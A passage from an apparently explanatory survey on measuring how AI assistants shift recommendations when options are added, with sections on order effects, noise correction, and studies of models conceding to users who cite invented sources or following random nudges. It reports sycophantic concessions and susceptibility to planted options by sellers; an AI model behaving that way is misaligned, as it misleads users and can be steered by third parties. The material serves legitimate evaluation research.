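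Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err toward assuming people had more choices, because this makes the worst type of mistake less likely. Their results come from toy environments in which they mostly chose at random which routes were available, a method they acknowledge is unrealistic. When they instead simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, one wrongly included route was enough to produce a regret of 0.67. In the thrifty traveler's case, assuming more choices would make matters worse, because the mistake was including services the traveler had never heard of.

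Observing real users partly solves this problem, because their lists already reflect what they don't know. But researchers can easily lose that advantage by giving participants a timetable of every service on the route before asking them to write to the assistant. Hardly anyone will then leave out the night bus through ignorance, so leaving it out will seem to reveal more about a user's priorities than it does when people write from memory.

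## How to separate the effect of content from order and noise

A tester has to establish that the night bus caused the shift before working out what it reveals about a user. Many models answer the same request slightly differently each time, and inserting an option can change the positions of the others. Either effect alone could explain a rise in the coach's probability from 30 percent in one request to 36 percent in the next.

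### Repeated calls and every order

Rajput and colleagues designed their October 2026 study around this problem. They tested Jev, a commercial *decision model* from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis before the first measurement, and then made 299,463 calls to the model.

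Each of the 2,500 texts had two labels, the correct one (A) and the wrong one that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run (B). The researchers asked Jev to choose between A and B, then asked again with a third label added. They tried five kinds of third label, ranging from a topic in an unrelated field to a paraphrase of B.

The experiment ran the two-label list three times in each order. It ran the three-label list in all six orders and repeated the two that put the new label last. Every comparison averages results from a list with A before B and a list with B before A, so a general preference for earlier labels cancels out. In the main comparison, the new label comes last, so A and B stay in the first two places.

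Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01 and often returns zero, which has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.005 to each probability before calculating the log-odds. They measured shifts only on the 647 texts where A and B had each received at least 5 percent probability in the preliminary run. The results therefore apply only to close calls, about a quarter of the texts.

### Subtracting the noise

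The measured shift for one text, ΔL, combines the real shift δ with the random errors on the two lists:

ΔL = δ + e₃ − e₂

Here e₃ is the error on the three-label list and e₂ the error on the two-label list. If the errors are independent, average zero and have variances σ₃² and σ₂², the squared shift is too large on average by exactly the amount of noise:

E[ΔL²] = δ² + σ₃² + σ₂²

Repeating each list shows how large the noise is. The difference n₃ between two runs of the same three-label list contains two errors and no real shift, so its square averages 2σ₃². The square of n₂, the difference between two runs of the two-label list, averages 2σ₂². Subtracting half of their sum therefore removes the noise:

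y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2, which averages δ²

Rajput and colleagues call y the *squared excess*. They average it over all the texts and take the square root, which gives the typical size of the real shift in nats.

A plain average of absolute shifts is misleading because positive and negative errors can't cancel out. Suppose the new label has no effect, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats on the two-label list and 0.15 on the three-label list. The absolute shift still averages 0.14 nats. Subtracting the average absolute difference between two runs of the shorter list, 0.11 nats, leaves a false shift of 0.03 nats because the longer list is noisier. In the researchers' check on simulated data with no real shift, this kind of subtraction was biased upward, while the squared excess averaged zero.

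Averaging the signed shifts can fail in the opposite way, by hiding effects that cancel out. If a label moves half the texts 0.3 nats towards A and the other half 0.3 nats towards B, the average shift is zero, but the root-mean-square shift is 0.3 nats.

The squared excess can be negative for a single text. If ΔL is 0.10 and the repeat differences are 0.20 and 0.10, y is −0.015. Testers have to keep these values, because dropping them would leave only the texts where noise exaggerated the shift. The method also assumes that the model doesn't change during the study, so the researchers ran the two-label lists again at the end, using 15,000 of the calls. The average shift from the first round was −0.001 nats.

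### What moved Jev's odds

| Added label | Typical shift, two main collections | Average shift towards A, new label last |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated field | 0.20 and 0.23 nats | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same collection | 0.20 and 0.21 nats | +0.03 |
| Similar to A | 0.31 and 0.26 nats | +0.01 |
| Similar to B | 0.32 and 0.24 nats | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 and 0.43 nats | +0.36 |

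All ten typical shifts were statistically significant, ranging from 0.20 to 0.52 nats after subtracting noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. In the banking collection, Jev's top answer changed for 5 to 6 percent of texts with each of the first four additions and for 15 percent with the paraphrase. It changed for 1 percent when the researchers repeated the same call.

The label similar to B took probability mainly from B, which helped the correct answer. This is the similarity effect, whereas the attraction effect would have helped B. The decoys in the hiring experiment were inferior versions of the target, but the labels similar to B were not inferior versions of B, so the study doesn't show whether Jev resists that kind of decoy.

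Even with these controls, content and order interact. The label similar to B moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats when it came last and 0.18 nats when it came first. A result from testing only one position would therefore hold only for that position.

The paraphrase works like the second bus in the red bus/blue bus problem, so it can show whether Jev's answers follow Luce's axiom or elimination by aspects. Both predictions below assume the paraphrase is as strong as B.

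| | Correct label A | Wrong label B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 66% | 34% | – |
| Luce's axiom predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev's answer | 64% | 24% | 12% |

Jev's answer falls between Luce's prediction and that of elimination by aspects. The correct label kept almost all of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase took only about a third of the wrong labels' combined share instead of the predicted half. The log-odds of A against B rose by 0.37 nats, about halfway between Luce's prediction of zero and the 0.69 nats predicted by elimination by aspects. This is the largest shift from any single added label, and also the easiest to defend, because giving a wrong answer a second name is no reason to doubt the right one.

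The shifts caused by unrelated labels are harder to defend, and they grow as the list gets longer. With A and B kept in the first two places, filling the list with labels from other fields moved the odds by 0.26 nats at four options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat can change a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86, depending on its direction. The long lists also lowered accuracy from 85.3 to 81.4 percent, although the added labels together received less than 7 percent of the probability.

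Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label nearly removed the dependence on the list. Adding options, up to a total of 128, never moved the odds by more than 0.02 nats. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than picking from a list, and the gap widened to almost 16 points at 128 options.

Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Prism-1* that this loss of accuracy is avoidable. They use Luce's work to show that a model satisfies his axiom and ignores order only if it scores each option independently of the rest of the list. They trained two open models to score options this way. These models were right 79.5 and 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 80.4 and 77.9 percent for versions trained on the same data that read the whole list. Jev's loss of accuracy may therefore come from how it handles yes/no questions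 rather than from scoring options independently. However, a model that scores the coach without seeing the night bus can't learn from the user's decision to list the bus, unless the request also mentions the list elsewhere.

Teng and colleagues also show how easily noise can be mistaken for manipulation. For each question, they tried ten irrelevant options and counted how often at least one of them moved the model's answer to a different original option. For Jev, this happened on 10.9 percent of questions. With ten identical copies of the question and nothing added, the rate was still 5.1 percent, because noise had ten chances to change the answer.

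In all of these results, the correct label depends on a customer's message or a news story, and a researcher or a program chose the other labels, so no user's intent is involved. The predicted shift for an unrelated label is zero, so the study can detect errors but not useful inferences. It also covers only one version of one model, and its findings may not hold for an assistant that writes out its reasoning.

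### How much order still matters

According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that language models tend to choose answers in particular positions, partly because of the letters A to D that label them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, also in 2023, found gaps in accuracy of roughly 13 to 75 percent when they reordered the options. They suspected that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices.

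Larger models have improved since then, at least on exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions and measured the gap in scores between the best and worst positions. The gap was 5 to 57 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, depending on the style of prompt, compared with 2 to 8 for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 to 8 for DeepSeek-V4. It nearly vanished when models reasoned at length before answering. But it can return in other languages, and GPT-5.2's rose to almost 21 points in Chinese.

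Exam questions may understate the problem for a travel assistant, because capable models usually answer them with high confidence. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested a small decision model called Laya on 951 questions and split the questions into thirds by the model's confidence. Reordering the options changed its answer on 54 percent of the questions in the least confident third, 16 percent in the middle third and 8 percent in the most confident third. This fits the suspicion from 2023 and suggests that order will matter most when the train and the coach are almost equally good.

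Position bias also appears in tasks without a correct answer. The shopping agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) picked the first of two products in 56 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when it had little reason to prefer either. Step-by-step reasoning may not do much to reduce this bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates attitudes to risk, such reasoning increased the position bias of four small models and in one case reversed its direction.

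A model's answers can also change with the order of the options even when it has no general preference for a position. Jev shows almost no average lean towards the first option in the study by Rajput and colleagues. Yet in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing pairs of political statements changed its choice in 8.8 and 8.5 percent of cases in two sets of comparisons, while repeating identical requests changed it in only 1.4 percent. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found something similar in a model they trained. Correcting for the model's average preference for each position didn't make its answers more stable, and most of the effect of order seemed to depend on the particular question.

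Liu and colleagues also tested ten existing decision models, counting a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order they tried. On difficult exam questions, the models lost between 13.5 and 64.2 percent of their average accuracy by this standard. When OpenAI's Decisions API sorted customers' requests, the loss grew from 2.2 percent with four options to 55.8 percent with 151.

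These losses are partly due to the strict standard, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of a slip on each call would get all 151 orders right only 47 percent of the time, even if order had no effect on its answers. For a commercial model whose answers vary, the loss is hard to interpret without repeating an identical prompt the same number of times.

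When the options are shuffled on every run, a changed answer could come from the new order or from random variation between runs. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models each question five times and reshuffled the answers every time. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. Each position received between 16.5 and 22.7 percent of the choices, close to the 20 percent expected by chance, so no position was a strong favorite. But these results don't show how many of the disagreements came from the new order and how many would have occurred anyway. Repeating some prompts with the options in the same order would have separated the two.

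### What averaging over orders removes

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the same question in several orders and average the answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a common version, which rotates the list until every option has been in every position once. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, averaging over eight random orders reduced the gap between average accuracy and accuracy in every order from 10.4 to 3.5 points, but took about eight times as much computation. They closed the gap in a single pass, with no loss of average accuracy, by processing each option independently of the others and giving them all the same starting position.

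Averaging makes answers more stable, but not necessarily better. *Bits or permutations?* mentions a finding by Ok and colleagues that averaging each order with its reverse can reduce disagreement partly by settling on the same wrong option.

Order can also hide part of a real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes experiments in which older models, including GPT-4, chose between two texts. Order alone decided about 40 percent of the comparisons. Suppose a travel assistant takes whichever option comes first in 40 percent of requests and chooses the coach in 80 percent of the rest. Averaged over both orders, it picks the coach 68 percent of the time. Its log-odds for the coach fall from 1.39 to 0.75 nats, so a test would underestimate how strongly it responds to the options themselves.

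The more basic objection is that the user may have chosen the order deliberately. In the earlier example, a list that starts with the coach gives log-odds of 0.56 nats that the user is budget-minded, and a list that starts with the train gives −0.69. An assistant that averages its log-odds over both orders gets −0.07 whichever list the user wrote. Averaging removes the assistant's position bias, but it also removes the 1.25-nat difference between the two lists. A model designed to ignore order has the same limitation.

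Liu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining order sensitivity only for orders that carry no meaning. *Stance Drift* (2026), which studies survey answers, considers keeping the conventional order from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" and treating its effect as part of normal communication. For the travel test, the simplest solution is to state in the prompt that a program shuffled the list. The order then carries no meaning, even if the user chose the options, so the tester can average over it.

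### A full test for the travel assistant

The following illustrative test uses hypothetical models. Each prompt states that half of all users are budget-minded and best served by the coach, and half are time-minded and best served by the train. The assistant sees either the train and the coach, or those two and the night bus, and gives the probability that each option is best for this user.

In one version of the prompt, users decide whether to list the night bus, and 60 percent of budget-minded users and 10 percent of time-minded users do so. The predicted shift towards the coach is then 2.60 nats, as calculated earlier. In the other version, a program adds the night bus to 35 percent of lists at random, so the predicted shift is zero. The night bus is equally common in both versions, because 35 percent of all users in the first version list it.

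There are two possible orders for the short list and six for the long one. Covering all of them for both versions and sending each prompt twice takes 32 requests. The tester averages the log-odds over the orders and uses the repeats to estimate the noise. Four models might then produce these results:

| Model | Shift when the user wrote the list | Shift when a program wrote it | Slope | Intercept |
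|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by Bayes' rule | 2.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns fully | 2.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learns cautiously | 0.8 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Reacts to any list | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last two columns come from drawing a straight line through each model's results:

observed shift = intercept + slope × predicted shift

The *slope* measures how much of the available information the model uses. The *intercept* is the shift when the night bus reveals nothing. It measures how far someone could exploit the model by adding options. An intercept of 1.5 nats would raise the coach's probability from 30 to 66 percent.

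The test needs both versions of the prompt, because either would be misleading on its own. With only user-written lists, the model that reacts to any list would seem to learn more than the cautious one, because its shift of 1.5 nats is closer to 2.60. With only program-written lists, the other three models would look identical, although one ignores the user's list and another learns all it can from that list.

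Economists and psychologists have long analyzed people's beliefs in a similar way. A formula from Grether (1980), for example, gives separate weights to a person's starting odds and to new evidence.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) gives a version of the formula that is a straight line in log-odds, like the one above. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires, and treats a slope below 1 as too little learning and a slope above 1 as overreaction. A slope below 1 would be unsurprising in a language model, since all the models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) changed their beliefs by less than the rule requires.

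### Reading the slope and the intercept with care

Any two points lie on a straight line, so two versions of the prompt can't show whether the relationship is linear. A tester could add versions in which users list the night bus at different rates. If 35 percent of budget-minded users and 25 percent of time-minded users list it, the predicted shift is 0.48 nats. If the original figures of 60 and 10 percent are swapped, the predicted shift is −2.60 nats. The swapped version is especially useful because it reverses the correct inference without changing the options, so a model that only associates night buses with thrift would still shift towards the coach.

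Two different models can also have the same slope of 0.31. One makes about a third of the correct shift every time, and the other makes the full shift in about a third of scenarios and none in the rest. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) checks for this in people by recalculating the slope without the cases in which beliefs didn't change.

An intercept near zero can be equally misleading, because program-added options might raise the odds in some scenarios and lower them in others. The average shift would then be zero, but a seller could still exploit each scenario. The squared excess would reveal this, so a tester should report it alongside the intercept for program-written lists.

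Jenkins and Cardei (2026) report in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* that slopes in forecasting tests were roughly four times larger when the model that prepared the evidence knew how events had turned out, even though it had instructions not to reveal the outcome. That model may have picked stronger evidence for the right answer. Someone who writes a budget-minded user's request could likewise add other hints of thrift, so versions of the request should differ only in the night bus and the statement of who listed it.

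The other problem is that a forecast that starts close to the truth has little room to improve. Log-odds have no upper limit, but rounding limits the forecasts a model can report. If the assistant already gives the coach a 95 percent chance against the train, a shift of 2.60 nats raises it to 99.6 percent, which a model like Jev would report as 100. Scenarios that start near even odds avoid this problem.

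The intercept also measures only exploitation that the assistant could recognize, because the prompt discloses that a program added the bus. The model that learns fully has an intercept of zero, but it would shift by 2.60 nats if a coach company passed off its night bus as the user's own option. Its intercept is therefore a minimum estimate of how far others can steer it.

### Measuring belief and choice separately

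The cautious model's shift of 0.8 nats has at least two possible causes. It may have changed its belief about the user by only 0.8 nats and acted on that change. Or it may have changed its belief by the full 2.60 nats but failed to act on most of that change. The slope is 0.31 either way, but better information about how users write lists would help only in the first case.

To tell them apart, the tester again has to ask about the user and about the options in separate conversations, because a model that has just called the user budget-minded may recommend the coach only to be consistent with that description.

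*Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) shows that a model's answer can contradict its own descriptions. The researchers asked eight models that can read images whether two objects in a picture had the same color or material. When a model answered wrongly, its separate descriptions of the two objects contained the right answer 66 percent of the time. The researchers then added these descriptions to the prompt for seven of the models. With the picture still in view, accuracy rose by 6.8 points, less than half of the possible gain. Without the picture, the models followed their descriptions 99.7 percent of the time, and accuracy rose by the full amount, about 15 points.

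The models were fairly small and the task was visual, so the size of the gap may not carry over to travel advice. But the experiment shows that a model can have the right information and still decide against it when it can also see the original material. A travel assistant might likewise judge the user correctly and still let the night bus affect its recommendation. The tester can check by giving the assistant its stated belief about the user twice, once with the list and once without. If the recommendation differs, the list is affecting it beyond that stated belief.

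The stated belief needs the same controls as the recommendation. It can vary between identical requests, and it may depend on whether the coach or the train is listed first. Without repeats and reordering, a tester could mistake noise or order effects in the stated belief for a real gap between it and the recommendation.

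## Whether current models' shifts follow what the options reveal

The full test measures how far a model's recommendation moves when a user adds the night bus, and compares that with how far it moves when a program adds the bus at random. A search in October 2026 found no experiment that makes this comparison, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from studies of defaults, disagreement, repetition and hints about the shopper, each of which covers part of the test.

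### Defaults and random suggestions

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets and earns points for the prizes inside. A table shows what each type of prize is worth but hides how many of each type a basket holds. The player loses 2 points for each count they uncover. In half of the games, the program first offered a default basket, which the player could accept without uncovering anything.

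The default was informative because it was always the basket with the most prizes. The instructions explained that it would pay the most if all prizes were worth the same. The default is a poorer guide when prize values differ. Suppose it holds 4 A prizes and 9 B prizes, while another basket holds 7 A and 3 B. If both types are worth 15 points, the default pays 195 points and the other basket 150. If A is worth 28 points and B only 2, the default pays 130 and the other basket 202.

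| Player | Average points without the offer | Average points with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.91 | 174.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.50 | 179.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 142.95 | 179.54 |
| GPT-4o | 162.70 | 179.54 |
| o3-mini | 158.89 | 179.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.08 | 177.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.58 | 175.61 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.26 | 179.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.03 | 178.28 |

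On its own, GPT-4o Mini scored below the 150 points earned by picking baskets at random, mainly because it spent points uncovering so many counts. With the offer, it did at least as well as people.

People chose the default basket 51 percent of the time without the offer and 88 percent with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33 to 99 percent, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at 89 to 91 percent. The offer raised the log-odds of choosing the default by about 1.95 nats for people and 5.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

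A discriminating player would accept less often when the prizes are very unequal. The three models that accepted every default didn't do this. For the other players, the paper reports how prize inequality relates to earnings, but not how it relates to acceptance. It does report that people accepted equally often whether or not the default was the best basket, but this wasn't a mistake, because every count was still hidden when they decided.

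Taking every default was also a good strategy. A basket with more prizes usually has more of the valuable ones. If the counts vary independently, the correlation between a basket's number of prizes and its value is 1 when A and B are worth 15 points each, and still about 0.76 when they are worth 28 and 2. Checking how many A prizes each of five baskets holds would use 10 points. The models benefited from an informative option, but their results don't show that they would have rejected a bad one.

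A second experiment tested a change that was closer to uninformative. At the start of some games, the program suggested a random one of the six baskets and uncovered its highest count for free. People took the suggested basket 37 percent of the time. Every model took it more often, from 62 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 64 percent for GPT-4o to 99 percent for Claude 3 Haiku.

Accepting the suggestion more than one time in six may be reasonable, because the free count is useful. But a random basket is no better than average in the long run, so a player who knows how the program works should not accept nearly every time. The models weren't told that the program chose the basket at random or that it always showed the highest count. A player who took that count as typical would overrate the basket. In some cases, then, the models may have reasoned soundly from a wrong assumption about where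 the suggestion came from.

This assumption lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 12 points. GPT-4o earned 171.43 points without a suggestion, while no model earned more than 158.88 with an early one. People earned about the same in both cases, with 170.97 points without a suggestion and 172.09 with an early one.

In a third experiment, the program made one type of prize, again picked at random, cheaper to check. Players could see what each prize was worth, so they could tell whether the discount applied to a prize that mattered. Overall, most models started with the discounted prize less often than people did. But when another prize was worth more, every model started with the discounted one more often than people did, so people were better at recognizing when a nudge was worth following.

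Comparing the first two experiments shows roughly how well players distinguish informative offers from random ones. People chose the informative default 88 percent of the time and the random suggestion 37 percent. GPT-4o chose them 100 and 64 percent of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku 100 and 99 percent. But the offers also differed in wording, number of baskets and what the player saw for free. A full test would keep these the same and tell players when a suggestion was random. It would also need a user to offer the options, since these experiments involved only the player and the program. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

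### Telling right users from wrong ones

An assistant that changes its recommendation less often may be better at spotting planted options, or it may only be more stubborn. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two. Suppose an assistant ought to switch to the coach when the user added the night bus and stick with the train when the coach company added it. Its *hit rate*, H, is how often it switches in the first case, and its *false-alarm rate*, F, is how often it switches in the second. The theory combines them into two measures:

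d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′, is the assistant's ability to discriminate. The second, c, is its reluctance to switch, and is negative for an assistant that switches readily.

| Hypothetical assistant | Switches when the user added the bus | Switches when the company added it | d′ | c |
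|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Eager | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Unable to tell | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The first three assistants are equally good at telling the two cases apart, but a test of only one case would rank them differently.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used these measures to study how seven models respond to users who disagree with them. They collected exam and mathematics questions that each model answered the same way every time, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or the right answer if it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the same sentence. The messages never contained an argument, and apart from the textbooks cited, their wording was the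 same whether the user was right or wrong. The table gives the results when the user cited a textbook.

| Model | Concedes to a wrong user | Concedes to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 14% | 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14% | 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81% | 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 78% | 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
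| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 98% | 0.27 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Llama's rates are too close to 100 percent to give a reliable d′, and DeepSeek's negative score could be chance. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain Llama's and DeepSeek's shifts, since they rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user only asked them to double-check (4 percent of the time for Llama, never for DeepSeek).

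When users cited textbooks instead of simply disagreeing, five models conceded more readily and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This is a poor result for those four models, because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real ones had an extra clue.

Correction rates alone would have been misleading. DeepSeek corrected its mistakes more often than either GPT-6 model, but it also gave up nearly every correct answer when a user cited a book that doesn't exist.

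The study has both halves of the comparison that a full test needs, but it varies the user's objections instead of the options. Without a predicted shift, it also can't establish how much a given objection should have moved a model. And the models could tell right users from wrong ones only by checking the answer against what they knew. A model can catch a false correction that way in chemistry or law, but it can't use what it knows about coaches to work out whether a user wrote "night bus".

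### Larger models and more reasoning

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product after a cue that suggested either indulgence or practicality. Model size didn't consistently change how much the cue influenced their choices, though one might expect better models to follow useful hints and ignore useless ones. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive to the cue than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was roughly three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were on average more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the cue's effect in any of the four Qwen 3 models and significantly increased it in two.

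The study suggests that models may infer a user's preferences from the context, which could explain why the most advanced ones reacted most. If so, their greater sensitivity comes partly from being better at inferring what users want.

Cues that revealed more about what the shopper wanted tended to have larger effects. Calling the purchase a treat rather than an ordinary one raised the premium version's share of choices by 248 percent. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by only 36 percent. The source of the money reveals little about what the shopper wants, particularly since the prompts said the shopper would keep any unspent balance. But five types of cue are too few to establish a trend, and without predicted shifts nobody can say whether 248 percent is too much or whether the gift card should have had no effect.

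Another result looks more like a failure to tell relevant cues from irrelevant ones. The researchers placed eight shopping problems about other products before the target problem, which had no cue of its own. Seven small and medium-sized models chose the premium version 49 percent of the time when all eight earlier problems carried practical cues, and 74 percent of the time when all eight carried indulgent cues. A model could reasonably infer something about a person's tastes if the same person faced all nine decisions, but the earlier cues should have had no effect if the problems were unrelated.

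The study lacks a version of each cue that carries no information, for example one stating that a program picked the sentence about the treat at random. The cues also appear in the user's message and don't change the options. The results therefore show that neither size nor reasoning reliably removes sensitivity to context, but not whether either improves a model's judgment about which context to use.

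### Repetition that adds no evidence

An exact repetition is one of the few changes whose information content is easy to calculate. Suppose a witness is twice as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the statement once raises its probability from 50 to 67 percent. Hearing it from ten such witnesses, each independent of the others, would raise it to 99.9 percent, but ten copies of one witness's statement leave it at 67. Similarly, if a night bus appears three times because the user pasted in three sets of search results, the repetition does not triple the evidence that the user is thrifty.

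Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied this in six models that are small by current standards (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). Each prompt contained a question, an assertion of one answer repeated up to 1,000 times, and a cue to respond. The researchers tracked the gap between two scores, the model's score for the asserted answer minus its score for the answer it would have given without the assertions. A positive gap means the asserted answer scored higher.

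They proved that in an idealized model with unlimited room for text, the gap approaches a limit as the repetitions increase. Roughly, this is because the model's attention mechanism takes weighted averages over the text, and adding more copies of the same passage changes those averages less and less. The limit depends on the question. Enough repetition will change the answer if the limit is positive, but no amount will if it is negative. In 80 to 86 percent of cases on average, estimates of the limit correctly predicted whether the real models' answers would change.

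Repetition therefore doesn't affect the models like accumulating evidence, but this doesn't show that they respond correctly. A rational listener would stop changing their answer after the first copy. In the paper's examples, some answers change at once, some never change and some change only after many repetitions. Those late changes are errors if the extra copies add no new information. The researchers report how well they could predict changes, but not how much of the total shift came after the first copy, so the size of the error is unclear. A full test would also need repetitions that carry information, such as the same recommendation from several independent travelers.

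Basta and colleagues' results suggest that repetition makes a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, readier to concede but barely affects how well it judges who is right. After plain disagreement, the model conceded to 4 percent of wrong users and 46 percent of right ones. When users repeated "No, the answer is" followed by their answer, up to five times, it conceded to 25 percent of wrong users and 83 percent of right ones. Its d′ went from 1.64 to 1.61, while c fell from 0.92 to −0.13. Part of the change may come from the blunter wording or the longer conversations, since plain disagreement lasted at most three turns.

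### Warnings and the price of resistance

A remedy for exploitation also has to be judged by its effect on honest users. Basta and colleagues tried two instructions on three of their models. The first was a general warning not to simply agree with the user. The second, which they call *evidence-gated revision*, told the model to re-check its answer when a user claimed expertise but not to change it because of the claim, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none. The table shows the results when users claimed expertise.

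| Model | Instruction | Concedes to a wrong user | Concedes to a right user | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 7% | 61% | 1.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Warning | 4% | 49% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Evidence gate | 1% | 32% | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97% | 99% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Warning | 79% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Evidence gate | 11% | 38% | 0.93 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62% | 88% | 0.84 |
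| Ministral 3 3B | Warning | 65% | 85% | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Evidence gate | 78% | 87% | 0.33 |

The gate nearly eliminated GPT-6 Luna's mistaken concessions, but it also cut the share of valid corrections the model accepted from three-fifths to about a third. The model's ability to tell valid corrections from invalid ones, measured by d′, did not reliably improve. Llama's did, especially when users cited textbooks, although part of the gain may only reflect that its rates were no longer stuck near 100 percent. Ministral 3B did not improve.

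Other remedies have had similar drawbacks. The harness that protected models from malicious advisers also removed most of the benefit of helpful ones. Rajput and colleagues asked the decision model Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, which nearly removed its dependence on the list but made it less accurate. Two milder remedies did little good or harm. The decoy warning in the hiring experiment had no significant average effect, and a reminder to consider a YouTuber's motives left models' judgments only weakly related to those motives.

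Neither of the instructions Basta and colleagues tested would suit the travel assistant as written. "Don't simply agree with the user" is bad advice when the assistant should follow the evidence in the user's own list. The evidence gate makes an exception for facts that only users can know about themselves, which include their priorities. But a night bus is only a hint about those priorities, and the exception helps only if the assistant already knows that the user added it.

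How much resistance is worth having depends on how common planted options are. If the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best value of c is

c = ln[P(planted) / P(user's own)] / d′

For the assistants with a d′ of 2, the best c is about −0.69 if 20 percent of night buses are planted. They then switch for 95 percent of users' own buses and 38 percent of planted ones, and handle 89 percent of cases correctly. If 80 percent are planted, the best c is 0.69, and they switch for only 62 percent of users' own buses and 5 percent of planted ones. With that c, they handle 89 percent of cases correctly when 80 percent of buses are planted, but only 69 percent when 20 percent are.

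A warning that makes a model more reluctant can therefore improve its results on a platform with many planted listings but worsen them on one without any. A higher d′ improves results on both. If d′ rose from 2 to 3, an assistant with no leaning either way would handle 93 percent of cases correctly instead of 84 percent, whatever the share of planted buses.

### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning has not reliably made models better at telling when a shift is warranted. It changed some choices in the basket game, but Cherep and colleagues found that neither reasoning nor examples of human play removed the models' oversensitivity to nudges. It had mixed effects on the grocery-shopping agents that Halimeh and colleagues tested. Basta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu in which step-by-step reasoning and reflection reduced harmful concessions only by also blocking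 valid corrections.

Of the two GPT-6 models, Luna Pro reasons more than Luna, but their d′ scores were almost identical when users claimed expertise, at 1.72 and 1.75. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more reasoning, because Luna Pro also receives about 1,425 tokens of hidden instructions that Luna doesn't.

Reasoning may fail to help because the model often lacks the information it needs. Thinking for longer about a list of three options, for example, doesn't reveal who added the third. The model could still recognize that this matters and ask or look for clues, but none of these studies measures whether models do so.

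### Stating the source

In their second experiment, Basta and colleagues gave the models a reliable label. Each model acted as a customer-support agent and could change the email address on an account only if the system reported that the user had passed a security check. The prompt included an instruction to trust this report. Users, whether or not they had passed, then applied pressure, for example by claiming expertise.

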